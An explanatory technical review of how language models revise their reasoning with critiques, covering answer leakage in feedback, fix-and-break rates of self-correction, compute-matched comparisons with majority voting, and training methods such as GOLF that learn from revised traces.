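Two pieces of feedback can both contain a correct solution and still differ in how useful they are. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared comments on a model's own steps with a complete reference solution. They used self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has extra text in its prompt, in this case either the comments or the reference solution. They trained a third version of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the only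 feedback was whether each answer was right.

The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, and the problems were ones that it rarely got right. A 32-billion-parameter critic received each attempt along with the reference solution. When an attempt was wrong, the critic copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one in the same notation, and continued to the final answer. After training on 282 problems, the solver made 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems:

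| Training signal | At least one of 12 correct | Majority vote correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 76.67% | 26.67% | 19.72% |
| Reference solution | 86.67% | 43.33% | 30.56% |
| Comments on the solver's steps | 90.00% | 56.67% | 35.83% |

Step-by-step comments beat the reference solution by 5.27 points in average accuracy and the plain reward by 16.11. But there were only 30 test problems, so the lead over the reference solution is one problem in the first column and four in the second. Kara and Ersoy also used the same test problems to pick the best stage of training separately for each score, which tends to inflate all the scores.

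Their explanation rests on how the feedback changes the probability of each token in the solver's attempt:

A = log P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, A is 0.69 and training reinforces the token. If the feedback lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1, A is −1.39 and training discourages the token. In Kara and Ersoy's examples, the comments produced positive values on correct steps and sharply negative ones around the error. The reference solution produced negative values nearly everywhere, even when the whole attempt was correct.

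For example, in the worked problem, a reference solution might count the 25 multiples of 4, then add the 8 multiples of 6 that are not also multiples of 4. This gives 33 without mentioning 41 or subtracting an overlap. Compared with this solution, the correct parts of attempt 2 look as unlikely as its mistake, so the model learns to avoid both.

The results also depended on what the critic quoted. When it repeated a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the copy of the model became more confident in the wrong step, which is consistent with contextual drag. When it wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the copy drifted away from the solver's wording. Quoting the correct steps but not the wrong one worked best. Kara and Ersoy suspect that this works because models tend to continue text that appears in the prompt, but they haven't tested this explanation.

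Both kinds of feedback included the final answer, so the study compares two ways of presenting a known solution. It doesn't show how well either would work if the critic had to find the errors by itself.

### Critics with and without the answer

A critic that has only the question and the attempt must find the error by its own reasoning, and it may find the wrong one or none. If the critic also has the correct answer, it can immediately identify 37 as wrong and work backward to find out why.

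A critic can be trained with the help of correct answers and then used without them. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a model check attempts step by step and rewrite them from the first step it marked as wrong. They kept a critique of a wrong attempt only if the rewrite reached the correct answer, and a critique that found no error only if the attempt was correct. The trained critic was then tested without answers on 500 competition problems. Discarding the attempts it marked as wrong raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 512 attempts from 65.4% to 68.4%. Revising single attempts with its critiques raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%.

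Huang and colleagues found accurate criticism of individual steps in mathematics hard to obtain. GOLF's "critique" there is instead a fixed sentence stating that the answer is incorrect and giving the correct one. In the worked problem, the correct answer, 33, would appear in the prompt after each of the two failed attempts, even if successful attempts were left out. The prompt also includes an instruction not to work backwards, but the reward depends only on the final answer. GOLF's gains in mathematics therefore show what training can achieve when correct answers are available, not what a model can do unaided. This objection doesn't apply to its feedback on code and explicit instructions, which comes from tests.

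Even when the critic isn't given the correct answer, the reviser may still see it, because a strong critic can solve the problem itself and put the solution in its critique. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only questions and failed attempts. In their sample critique, GPT-4o goes through the attempt step by step, outlines the correct method and ends with the correct answer, 7/25.

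Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the answer helps on its own. They took questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all four attempts, even after reinforcement learning, and had it revise each attempt. The model solved 7.05% of the questions when told only that its attempt was wrong, 6.88% when also given the correct answer, and 55.37% when given the step-by-step critiques. Surprisingly, the model rarely repeated an answer it had just read, and a stronger model might well behave differently. The critiques clearly provided something that the answer alone did not, but in cases like the sample, what they provided was most of a solution.

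A description of a revision method should therefore specify both what the critic had and what its critiques contained.

| What the critic has | Example | How the answer can reach the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the attempt | GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' test | The critic solves the problem itself |
| Also the fact that the attempt is wrong | The main tests by Cupiał and colleagues | The critic solves the problem itself |
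| Also the correct answer | GOLF's training in mathematics | The critique states the answer or points to it |
| Also a full solution | The critic in Kara and Ersoy's study | The critique repeats steps from the solution |

The second row is easy to overlook because in many experiments a program has already checked the answer, so the critic doesn't have to decide whether there is an error. Without that check, the critic has to decide for itself. This was the hard part for the models in *Self-Refine*, which approved nearly all of their own mathematics.

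### Three critiques that reveal more and more

Here are three levels of criticism for the two wrong attempts in the worked problem:

| What the critique reveals | Attempt 1 (answer 41) | Attempt 2 (answer 37) |
|---|---|---|
| The location of the error | "The mistake is in the step where you add 25 and 16." | "The mistake is in the sentence about numbers on both lists." |
| The corrected step | "The sum counts the multiples of 12 twice. There are 8 of them, so subtract 8." | "Numbers on both lists are multiples of 12, and there are 8 of those." |
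| The answer | "The correct answer is 33." | "The correct answer is 33." |

If the feedback gives only the location of the error, the reviser still has to work out the overlap. If it gives the corrected step, the reviser only has to compute 41 − 8. If it gives only the answer, 33, the reviser can work backward from it.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical estimate of how many tries each level of feedback saves. Suppose a solution has L steps, with S choices at each step. If the reviser learns only whether the final result is right, it may have to search through about S^L sequences. If the critic always points to the first wrong step, the reviser can fix one step at a time, in about S × L tries. If the critic also corrects that step, about L tries are enough. For 10 steps with 5 choices each, the three totals are nearly 10 million, 50 and 10. The calculation assumes a critic that never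 makes mistakes, so real savings will be smaller.

In this account, knowing the final answer does not improve the worst case, because 33 doesn't identify the steps that lead to it.

### Critics that know the answer but may only hint

Some methods show the critic a reference answer to make its feedback more accurate, but try to keep that answer out of the feedback. In *From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which generates training data for agents that use software tools, a verifier compares each failed tool call with the correct one and writes a hint meant to guide the agent without exposing the answer. For open-ended writing tasks, the critic in GOLF compares a response with a high-quality reference, but is instructed not to mention or copy the reference.

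In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues add a filter that masks the correct answer if it appears in the critic's feedback. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, is given the answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It must explain which step is wrong and how to proceed, but not reveal the answer. With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 after up to ten attempts, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks answers in a similar way.

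Even such well-informed hints did not always work. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on the same test. It attributed every failure to the solver not using the feedback, rather than to the quality of the feedback. So critics that know the answer can leave the reviser with real work to do, but masking the answer doesn't guarantee this, because the filter leaves intermediate steps in place. For example, it would remove 33 from a critique but keep "there are 8 multiples of 12".

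Feedback on multiple-choice questions can leak the answer in the same way. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) gives an example of feedback that never names the correct option but explains enough to rule out all the others.

Whether a critique counts as a leak depends on the test. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a judge looks only for the final answer or an equivalent expression, and allows methods and partial set-ups. The corrected steps in the table above would pass. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models to tutor, uses a stricter judge that also rejects a tutor for naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or for laying out the whole solution and leaving only arithmetic. Phrasing the hint as a question makes no difference. The corrected steps would probably fail this test, because they leave only a subtraction.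 A critique that gives only the location of the error would pass both tests.

For answer-blind revisions, the safest arrangement is a critic that doesn't have the answer, followed by a check that removes any answer the critic has worked out itself. The stricter test is better for that check when the aim is to find out whether the reviser can supply the missing step.

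## Revising the trace, and deciding whether to keep the revision

After the model revises its reasoning, the people running the method need a rule for choosing which version to keep. A revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, and they can't tell which has happened unless they already know the correct answer.

### The revision loop

Most published methods are versions of one loop:

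1. Continue or rewrite: the model extends its latest trace or writes it out afresh.
2. Criticise: a critic looks for errors in the result.
3. Correct: the model writes a revision with the trace and the critique in its prompt.
4. Compare: a rule decides whether the revision replaces the version before it.
5. Stop or repeat: another rule decides whether to go round again.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) run this loop without training or outside help. One model writes eight independent attempts, then takes each through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, with a different prompt for each role. It revises each attempt without access to the others. Each new version always replaces the previous one, and no attempt stops early. The only comparison is a majority vote over the eight final answers. This takes 104 model calls per problem, compared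 with eight for an ordinary majority vote.

They tested four open models on five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and the AIME. The verifier is a separate 32-billion-parameter model trained to score solutions. These are the average accuracies.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 8 | Best of 8, chosen by the verifier | Vote over 8 refined attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
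| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3% | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.2% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% |

For every model, refinement also averaged higher than two search methods that explore several continuations while the model is still writing. It did not lead on every benchmark, though. On the two AIME sets, where one question is worth 3.3 points, the verifier matched or beat refinement in five of eight cases. More rounds did not steadily raise scores. On an easier contest, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three and 42.5% after four.

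The critiques account for only a small part of the gain. On MATH-500, the smallest model scored 29.4% with an ordinary vote and 58.0% with refinement. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critic but still let the model rewrite its traces, it scored 55.6%.

They also print the full record of one geometry problem. In a triangle ABC with AB = BC, a line through A runs parallel to BC, a diagram marks an angle of 124°, and the task is to find another angle, x, which is 28°. Five of the eight attempts ended with this answer, so the vote was correct. Another attempt had the right answer after rounds 2 and 3 but changed it to a wrong one in round 4, when the critic missed the new error.

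A further attempt answered 28° in every round while its reasons kept changing. Round 1 put the 124° at B. In round 2 the critic objected to a muddled step but introduced a right angle that is not in the problem, and the model responded by moving the 124° to A and making the angles at B and C equal. By round 4 the 124° was back at B. The round 2 argument is invalid, because when AB = BC the equal angles are at A and C, though Bilal and colleagues present it as the first valid one. The answer stayed the same because (180 − 124) / 2 = 28 wherever the angles are placed. The prompt included the previous trace and its answer each time, so the model may have been fitting reasons to a number it had already been given.

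### Counting what revision fixes and breaks

Three numbers decide whether a round of revision pays. Let a be the accuracy before revision, b the share of right answers that revision breaks, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model gets 60 problems out of 100 right, so a = 0.60, with b = 0.05 and c = 0.20. Revision breaks 3 of the 60 right answers and fixes 8 of the 40 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 0.65. To break even, it would have to break 8 of the 60:

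break-even b = (1 − a)c ÷ a = 0.08 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.133

So revision helps this model as long as it breaks fewer than about 13% of its right answers. A model that starts at 90% has more right answers to lose, so with the same c its limit is only 2.2%, and a b of 0.05 would lower its accuracy to 87.5%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixes and breaks for 29 open models that reconsidered their answers with no new information. Three of the results show how starting accuracy matters. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages.

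| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 230 of 1,319 | 381 (35.0%) | 44 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 (48.1%) | 44 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 (35.0%) | 159 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell because it had so many more of them. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On BoolQ, Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and pressing the model to change its answer added more spoiled right answers than corrected wrong ones.

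The fix rate can also fall as models improve, because their remaining errors are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest model tested, at 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%.

If b and c stay the same from round to round, the formula also predicts where repeated revision ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy moves towards a fixed limit:

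limit = c ÷ (b + c)

With b = 0.05 and c = 0.20, the limit is 0.80. The gap to it shrinks by a quarter each round, so the model that started at 0.60 goes to 0.65, 0.69, 0.72 and so on, while one that started at 0.90 falls towards 0.80. Yang and colleagues measured both rates over a single round, and their predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of revision on several models and tasks. The models are all old, and each was shown only its previous answer, not the whole history. The theory also explains how a score can stay level while individual answers change. At the limit, each round breaks 4 right answers in every 100 problems and fixes 4 wrong ones.

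### Which version to keep, and when to stop

Any b above zero is a reason not to keep the latest revision automatically. Early methods routinely kept it, as *SCREWS* (Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. *SCREWS* instead let the model choose between its original and its revision. It also found that revision worked better when the model changed its method. When ChatGPT revised its ordinary step-by-step solutions to GSM8K in the same style, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.0%. When it revised them by breaking the problem into smaller questions, accuracy rose to 73.7%. Solutions first written using smaller questions got slightly worse when revised the same way, but improved from 71.9% to 74.0% when the model switched to ordinary steps.

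Attempt 3 in the worked problem correctly found 33 numbers divisible by 4 or by 6. Suppose a critic wrongly objects that numbers divisible by both must be multiples of 24, and the model revises its answer to 37. Keeping the last version gives 37. A vote between the two versions is a tie, so voting needs more attempts. A verifier judging which trace is sound might accept the same false claim. The remaining rule keeps the original unless the critic identifies a specific error and a check confirms it. The objection fails that check because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but is not a multiple of 24, so the answer stays 33.

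Voting works well when the attempts are independent and a program can compare their answers. Bilal and colleagues depend on voting. At some depths, their corrections to single attempts did more harm than good, but harm scattered over eight attempts seldom changes the most common answer.

Computer programs can't be compared so easily, since two correct ones may look nothing alike. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to verify its own programs. The model judges each version eight times, and the version it most often judges correct is kept. If versions tie, the earlier one is kept, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to break a correct program while revising it. Verification is still the weak point. In a test with eight attempts per problem and no revision, at least one attempt was correct for about 54% of problems,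 but the verdicts picked a correct one for about 48%.

Favouring the original can be so cautious that revision has no effect on accuracy. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B could replace an answer only by explicitly choosing to change it. It kept all 533 of its right answers but corrected none of its wrong ones. Zhang also trained simple classifiers to decide from the first answer alone whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning test, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier prevented all of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the test questions were kept out of the tuning.

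Like selection rules, most stopping rules have the weakness of relying on the model's opinion of its own work. Bilal and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of rounds. Zhang, Guo and colleagues stop when all eight verdicts are favourable. *ReVISE* (2025) trains the model to write a special marker to start another try, and *CoRefine* (2026) has a controller that uses the model's confidence to choose between rechecking an approach and trying a different one. A developer with a few hundred solved problems can more simply measure b and c on them and stop revising once the formula predicts no gain.

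### Revising without outside feedback

Using the correct answer to stop the loop makes revision look much better than it is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that several early successes depended on this. If the loop ends as soon as the answer is right, revision never gets the chance to break anything, and b is zero by construction. They ran the same procedure on GSM8K with and without that help:

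| Model | One attempt | Revised until right, two rounds at most | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

On a multiple-choice test with five options, guessing did about as well as self-correction when only wrong answers were revised. Guessing among the remaining options after each wrong answer would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, while its own corrections raised it to 89.7%. For GPT-4, guessing did better than self-correction.

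Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which produced nine responses in total. A vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

That was a fair verdict on the models of 2023, but results from 2026 depend much more on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models by asking them to revise with no outside feedback. In one task, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and they could check a proposed solution against each condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on this task without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam offer no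 such check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4% on them. It changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 16% of its wrong answers. This supports asking for a specific error before changing an answer, since revision did least harm where errors are easy to demonstrate. But the paper compared revision only with a single attempt, so the gains don't show that revising was the best use of the extra computation.

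### Comparisons at equal token budgets

Revision makes a model write several times as much, and other ways of writing more also raise accuracy. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, therefore counted every token each method generated, including critiques, reflections and messages between debaters, and compared the method's score with that of a majority vote using the same number of tokens.

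The seven methods were a single attempt, a single attempt with a plan, Self-Refine, two forms of Reflexion, debate, and having the model pick the best of its own eight attempts. Mirzaei tested them on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, but ran only four of the methods on the largest model. For the baseline, each model made 16 independent attempts at each question. Repeated draws from these attempts give the accuracy of a vote among any number of them from one to 16, so each method can be compared with a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

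In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat the vote. Ten were reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant after a stricter correction for running 36 tests. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on MATH-500:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
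| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Model picks the best of 8 | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, at roughly five to six times the cost. Either it changed almost nothing, or it broke as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones.

Reflexion in its original form retries only if the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers right, so it never retried. Reflexion still scored respectably with that model because it amounted to a single attempt, which used little compute. Mirzaei added the forced version for this reason.

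The cleanest test compares two ways of choosing an answer from the same eight attempts. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% when it picked the attempt it preferred and 69.3% when the most common answer was used. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger model's choice usually matched the majority answer. On the few questions where the two differed and one was right, the majority answer was usually the right one.

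These models are small and old, and a test of 150 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least five or six points. Mirzaei also stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. Leaving out the affected questions changes some results. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's choice among eight attempts then beats the vote on MATH-500 by 2.7 points. Another limitation is that mathematics suits voting. Still, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found that self-refinement brought only small gains for the compute it used, mainly in models of middling ability, which have errors left to fix and some skill at fixing them.

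In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) report the opposite. They gave five open models with at least 20 billion parameters the same token budget for either repeated revision or independent attempts, and revision did better in 43 of 45 settings. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six rounds of revision and 30.0% with a vote over six attempts. But each call could produce at most 4,096 tokens. A chain of revisions can continue where the last call broke off, whereas an independent attempt ends when it reaches the limit. According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, this model scored 70.3% on the same contest. A vote over six attempts should not score 40 points lower than that, so the limit probably cut many of them short. On graduate science questions, revision led by less than five points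 in 10 of 15 settings and trailed slightly in another.

The case for revision is stronger when the model has been trained to revise. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested their 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems. When each method used 160,000 tokens per problem, repeatedly verifying and revising one program solved about 49%, while using the same verifier to choose among independent programs solved about 45%. Revision levelled off at about 55%. Running 16 revision chains in parallel raised the figure to about 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Revision was not compared with a majority vote here, and both methods used a verifier that was usually right.

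A fair comparison of revision with majority vote therefore gives both methods the same model, questions and total tokens, and enough room in each call to finish an answer. The total includes the critiques and, ideally, the text the model has to reread. Mirzaei left out the reread text, which favoured revision. Neither method may use the correct answers to decide when to stop or which answer to keep. The comparison needs enough questions to support the claimed difference, and should include how often revision took place and how many answers it fixed and broke. The refinement gap of Wang and colleagues meets only part of this standard, because the vote gets no extra attempts to match the tokens used to write the revision.

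*Refining Over Resampling* falls short in the same way, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge. If eight attempts use eight times as much compute as one, their figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much for the other three models. With equal compute, the vote could cover roughly 50 to 270 attempts. The extra attempts might add little, because Bilal and colleagues found that new attempts mostly repeat a few lines of reasoning. The starting point is a bigger worry, because Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, scored 58.0% on its share of MATH-500 with a plain vote over eight attempts. Bilal and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that score only after four rounds of refinement. They don't say whether their model was instruction-tuned. If it wasn't, the extra rounds may mostly have helped it finish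 its answers and state them in a form the grader could read.

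## Training a model on its revised traces

Revising an answer while the user waits improves only that answer and takes extra computation every time. It may also be impossible, because the known answers and tests that a critic uses to find what went wrong often exist only for training problems. Developers therefore train the model on its revisions, so that it solves more problems at the first attempt.

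Training a model to revise its answers with feedback doesn't automatically improve its first answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, rewarded a model for both its first answer and a second answer written after feedback. The second answers improved, but the first barely did. A useful training method has to transfer what the model can do with feedback to prompts that contain none.

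### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes some text, a program or a judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = reward of the attempt − mean reward of its group

The update raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for an attempt with a negative one. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Huang and colleagues leave this out of GOLF. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, groups of eight give these advantages:

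| Group | Mean reward | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 8 correct | 1 | 0 | none present |

When all eight attempts fail, each attempt's reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *MulFeRL* that this happens most often on the problems the model most needs to learn. All eight attempts fail about 66% of the time if the model solves a problem one time in 20, and about 92% of the time if it solves the problem one time in 100.

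Replacing one of the eight failures with a successful revision turns the first row of the table into the second. The update then strongly favours the revision and slightly discourages each of the seven remaining failures.

Comparing revisions only with one another would bring back the same problem. If feedback is so helpful that all eight revisions succeed, their advantages are zero, even though the model still fails without feedback. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first attempts instead. If all eight first attempts failed, that mean is 0, so every successful revision has an advantage of 1.

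### How GOLF builds and uses its revisions

GOLF gets a similar contrast by placing a revision among the failures. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts. A program or a judge model scores each one and supplies a critique.
2. The model writes eight revisions from the pooled failures and critiques, and the same program or judge scores them.
3. If the mean reward of the original attempts is below 1/8, one successful revision, picked at random, replaces one of the failures. If no revision succeeded, the group stays as it was.
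4. The model trains on both the original group, including any inserted revision, and the group of revisions. Each group has its own mean.

With right-or-wrong scoring, a group's mean score is below 1/8 only if every attempt failed, so GOLF never inserts a revision into a group that already contains a success.

A single revision can therefore enter training twice. In the group of revisions, it is a response to the long prompt that produced it and teaches the model to revise. It can also be inserted into the original group as a response to the question alone, which teaches the model to solve the problem unaided. Huang and colleagues expect the two to reinforce each other, because a model that revises better supplies more successful revisions to insert. In their experiments, inserting revisions reduced the frequency of all-failure groups by about 32%.

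### A revision paired with a different prompt

The model writes the inserted revision with the failures and critiques in its context, but it is then trained on that revision as if the context had contained only the question.

The mismatch shows up in the importance ratio, which adjusts for any difference between the model that wrote a text and the model now training on it. For an ordinary attempt, the ratio for each token is:

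ratio = P_new(token | question, earlier tokens) ÷ P_old(token | question, earlier tokens)

P_old is the model that wrote the text and P_new is the model during the update. At the start of an update they are the same, so the ratio is 1. For an inserted revision, GOLF uses:

ratio = P_new(token | question, earlier tokens) ÷ P_old(token | question, failed attempts, critiques, earlier tokens)

This ratio can be far from 1 even before the model changes, because the two prompts differ. GOLF replaces the ratio, u, with u ÷ (u + 0.1) to give more emphasis to tokens that the model would rarely write from the question alone. It also removes the usual limit on how much the ratio can affect an update.

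Calculus gives the weight that each token's log-probability has in the update. With the plain ratio, the weight is u. With GOLF's reshaped ratio, it is 0.1u ÷ (u + 0.1)². Here are two tokens from a revision of the worked problem, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability with failures and critiques | Probability from the question alone | Ratio | Plain weight | GOLF's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
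| "25", the number of multiples of 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| "12", in "multiples of 12" | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The plain ratio puts most of the weight on "25", which the model would have written anyway. GOLF puts three times as much weight on "12" as on "25". This makes sense, since "12" is what the model was missing, but it also concentrates training on the steps where the model relied most on the extra text.

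Song and colleagues show that weighting each trace by the product of its tokens' ratios gives an exact correction, meaning the update is right on average. If a model writes a solution 50% of the time with feedback and 1% of the time without, the weight is 0.02, and 50% × 0.02 brings the solution back to 1%. But the product is unstable over long texts. A trace of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.99 each gets a weight of about 0.00004, while a ratio of 1.01 each gives about 21,000, so a few traces can dominate an update. In Song and colleagues' experiments, leaving the ratio out worked better than either the full correction or a limited one. GOLF uses separate, reshaped ratios, so its correction isn't exact either.

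A model trained on such a trace might learn the rule about common multiples, or it might only learn to state an overlap confidently. In mathematics, GOLF's critiques give the answer, so the model may have chosen a step only because it led to 33.

GOLF's mathematics prompt also tells the model not to mention the earlier attempts or the feedback. This is sensible, because a trace that refers to "attempt 2" would be confusing as a response to the question alone. But it means the model trains on an inserted trace that omits the attempts and feedback that shaped it.

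In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report that when prompts revealed parts of a solution, training rewards rose quickly but accuracy on the MATH-500 test stagnated. They believe the model learned to complete a partial solution instead of finding its own. Their method, HINT, gives the model an abstract hint about strategy when all of its attempts at a problem have failed. Like GOLF, it then trains the model on the resulting response as if the prompt had contained only the question. It also gives less weight to problems where the updates are unstable.

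These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Training | Extra material | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 39.9% | 55.1% |
| LUFFY | Complete solutions | 40.8% | 53.9% |
| BREAD | Partial solutions | 39.9% | 55.9% |
| HINT | Abstract hints | 42.9% | 57.3% |

HINT's gains show that the mismatch can be harmless for accuracy, or at least that its benefits can outweigh the harm. LUFFY did worse than GRPO outside mathematics on all three models tested, which fits the concern about revealing too much of the solution. But a larger model wrote LUFFY's solutions, so their unfamiliar style could also explain the result. BREAD matched or beat GRPO on both averages for all three models, so revealing part of a solution does not always hurt performance.

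### GOLF's results in mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with several other ways of training Qwen3-8B, and also removed each source of feedback in turn. Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, revises an attempt using only its critique. IFBench tests whether responses obey explicit instructions. All the scores are percentages:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | IFBench |
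|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.97 | 19.60 | 61.32 | 27.00 |
| Imitating the best revisions | 42.08 | 27.50 | 67.81 | 34.33 |
| GRPO | 55.05 | 38.02 | 78.61 | 35.65 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.49 | 37.86 | 77.58 | 36.33 |
| GOLF | 58.49 | 41.65 | 80.74 | 38.33 |
| GOLF without other attempts | 53.02 | 40.30 | 82.06 | 36.67 |
| GOLF without critiques | 55.64 | 39.37 | 79.43 | 35.67 |

GOLF beat GRPO and Critique-GRPO on every test here, and again with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its leads are modest. On AIME 2024 it scored 3.44 points higher than GRPO, which is about one of the 30 problems, and the paper gives no error margins for that difference.

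The last two rows are the most informative for rationalisation. In mathematics, removing the critiques also takes the correct answer out of the prompt. Averaged over the three contests, GRPO scores 57.2%, GOLF without critiques 58.1% and full GOLF 60.3%. About 70% of GOLF's gain over GRPO therefore disappears along with the answer. The failed attempts also contribute, since removing them lowers the average to 58.5%, although the AMC score rises. (The paper's text gives larger losses in mathematics, 6.6% without the other attempts and 4.9% without critiques, but the scores above imply about 3.0% and 3.6%.)

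### GOLF's results on other tasks

GOLF solved 47.71% of the programming problems, compared with 44.08% for GRPO and 47.51% for a self-distillation method that also used feedback from running the code.

Open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing have no correct answer to check against, so during training a judge model compared each response with one written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored the final tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, GOLF averaged 50.19 across six measures, while the best alternative averaged 40.92. Nearly half of that lead comes from one measure, a win rate adjusted for length, on which GOLF scored 69.67 and the alternative 43.31. Without the adjustment, the scores on the same test were 53.42 and 47.45. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF led by only about two points.

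Huang and colleagues used the open-ended tasks to check which parts of the design mattered. These are averages over five measures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with 8 attempts | 38.84 |
| GRPO with 16 attempts | 41.08 |
| GOLF | 49.55 |
| GOLF, imitating the revisions | 36.14 |
| GOLF, inserting a revision every time | 35.99 |

GOLF generates 16 traces per problem, eight attempts and eight revisions, so a fair baseline makes 16 attempts. Doubling the baseline's attempts from eight to 16 reduces GOLF's lead by only about a fifth.

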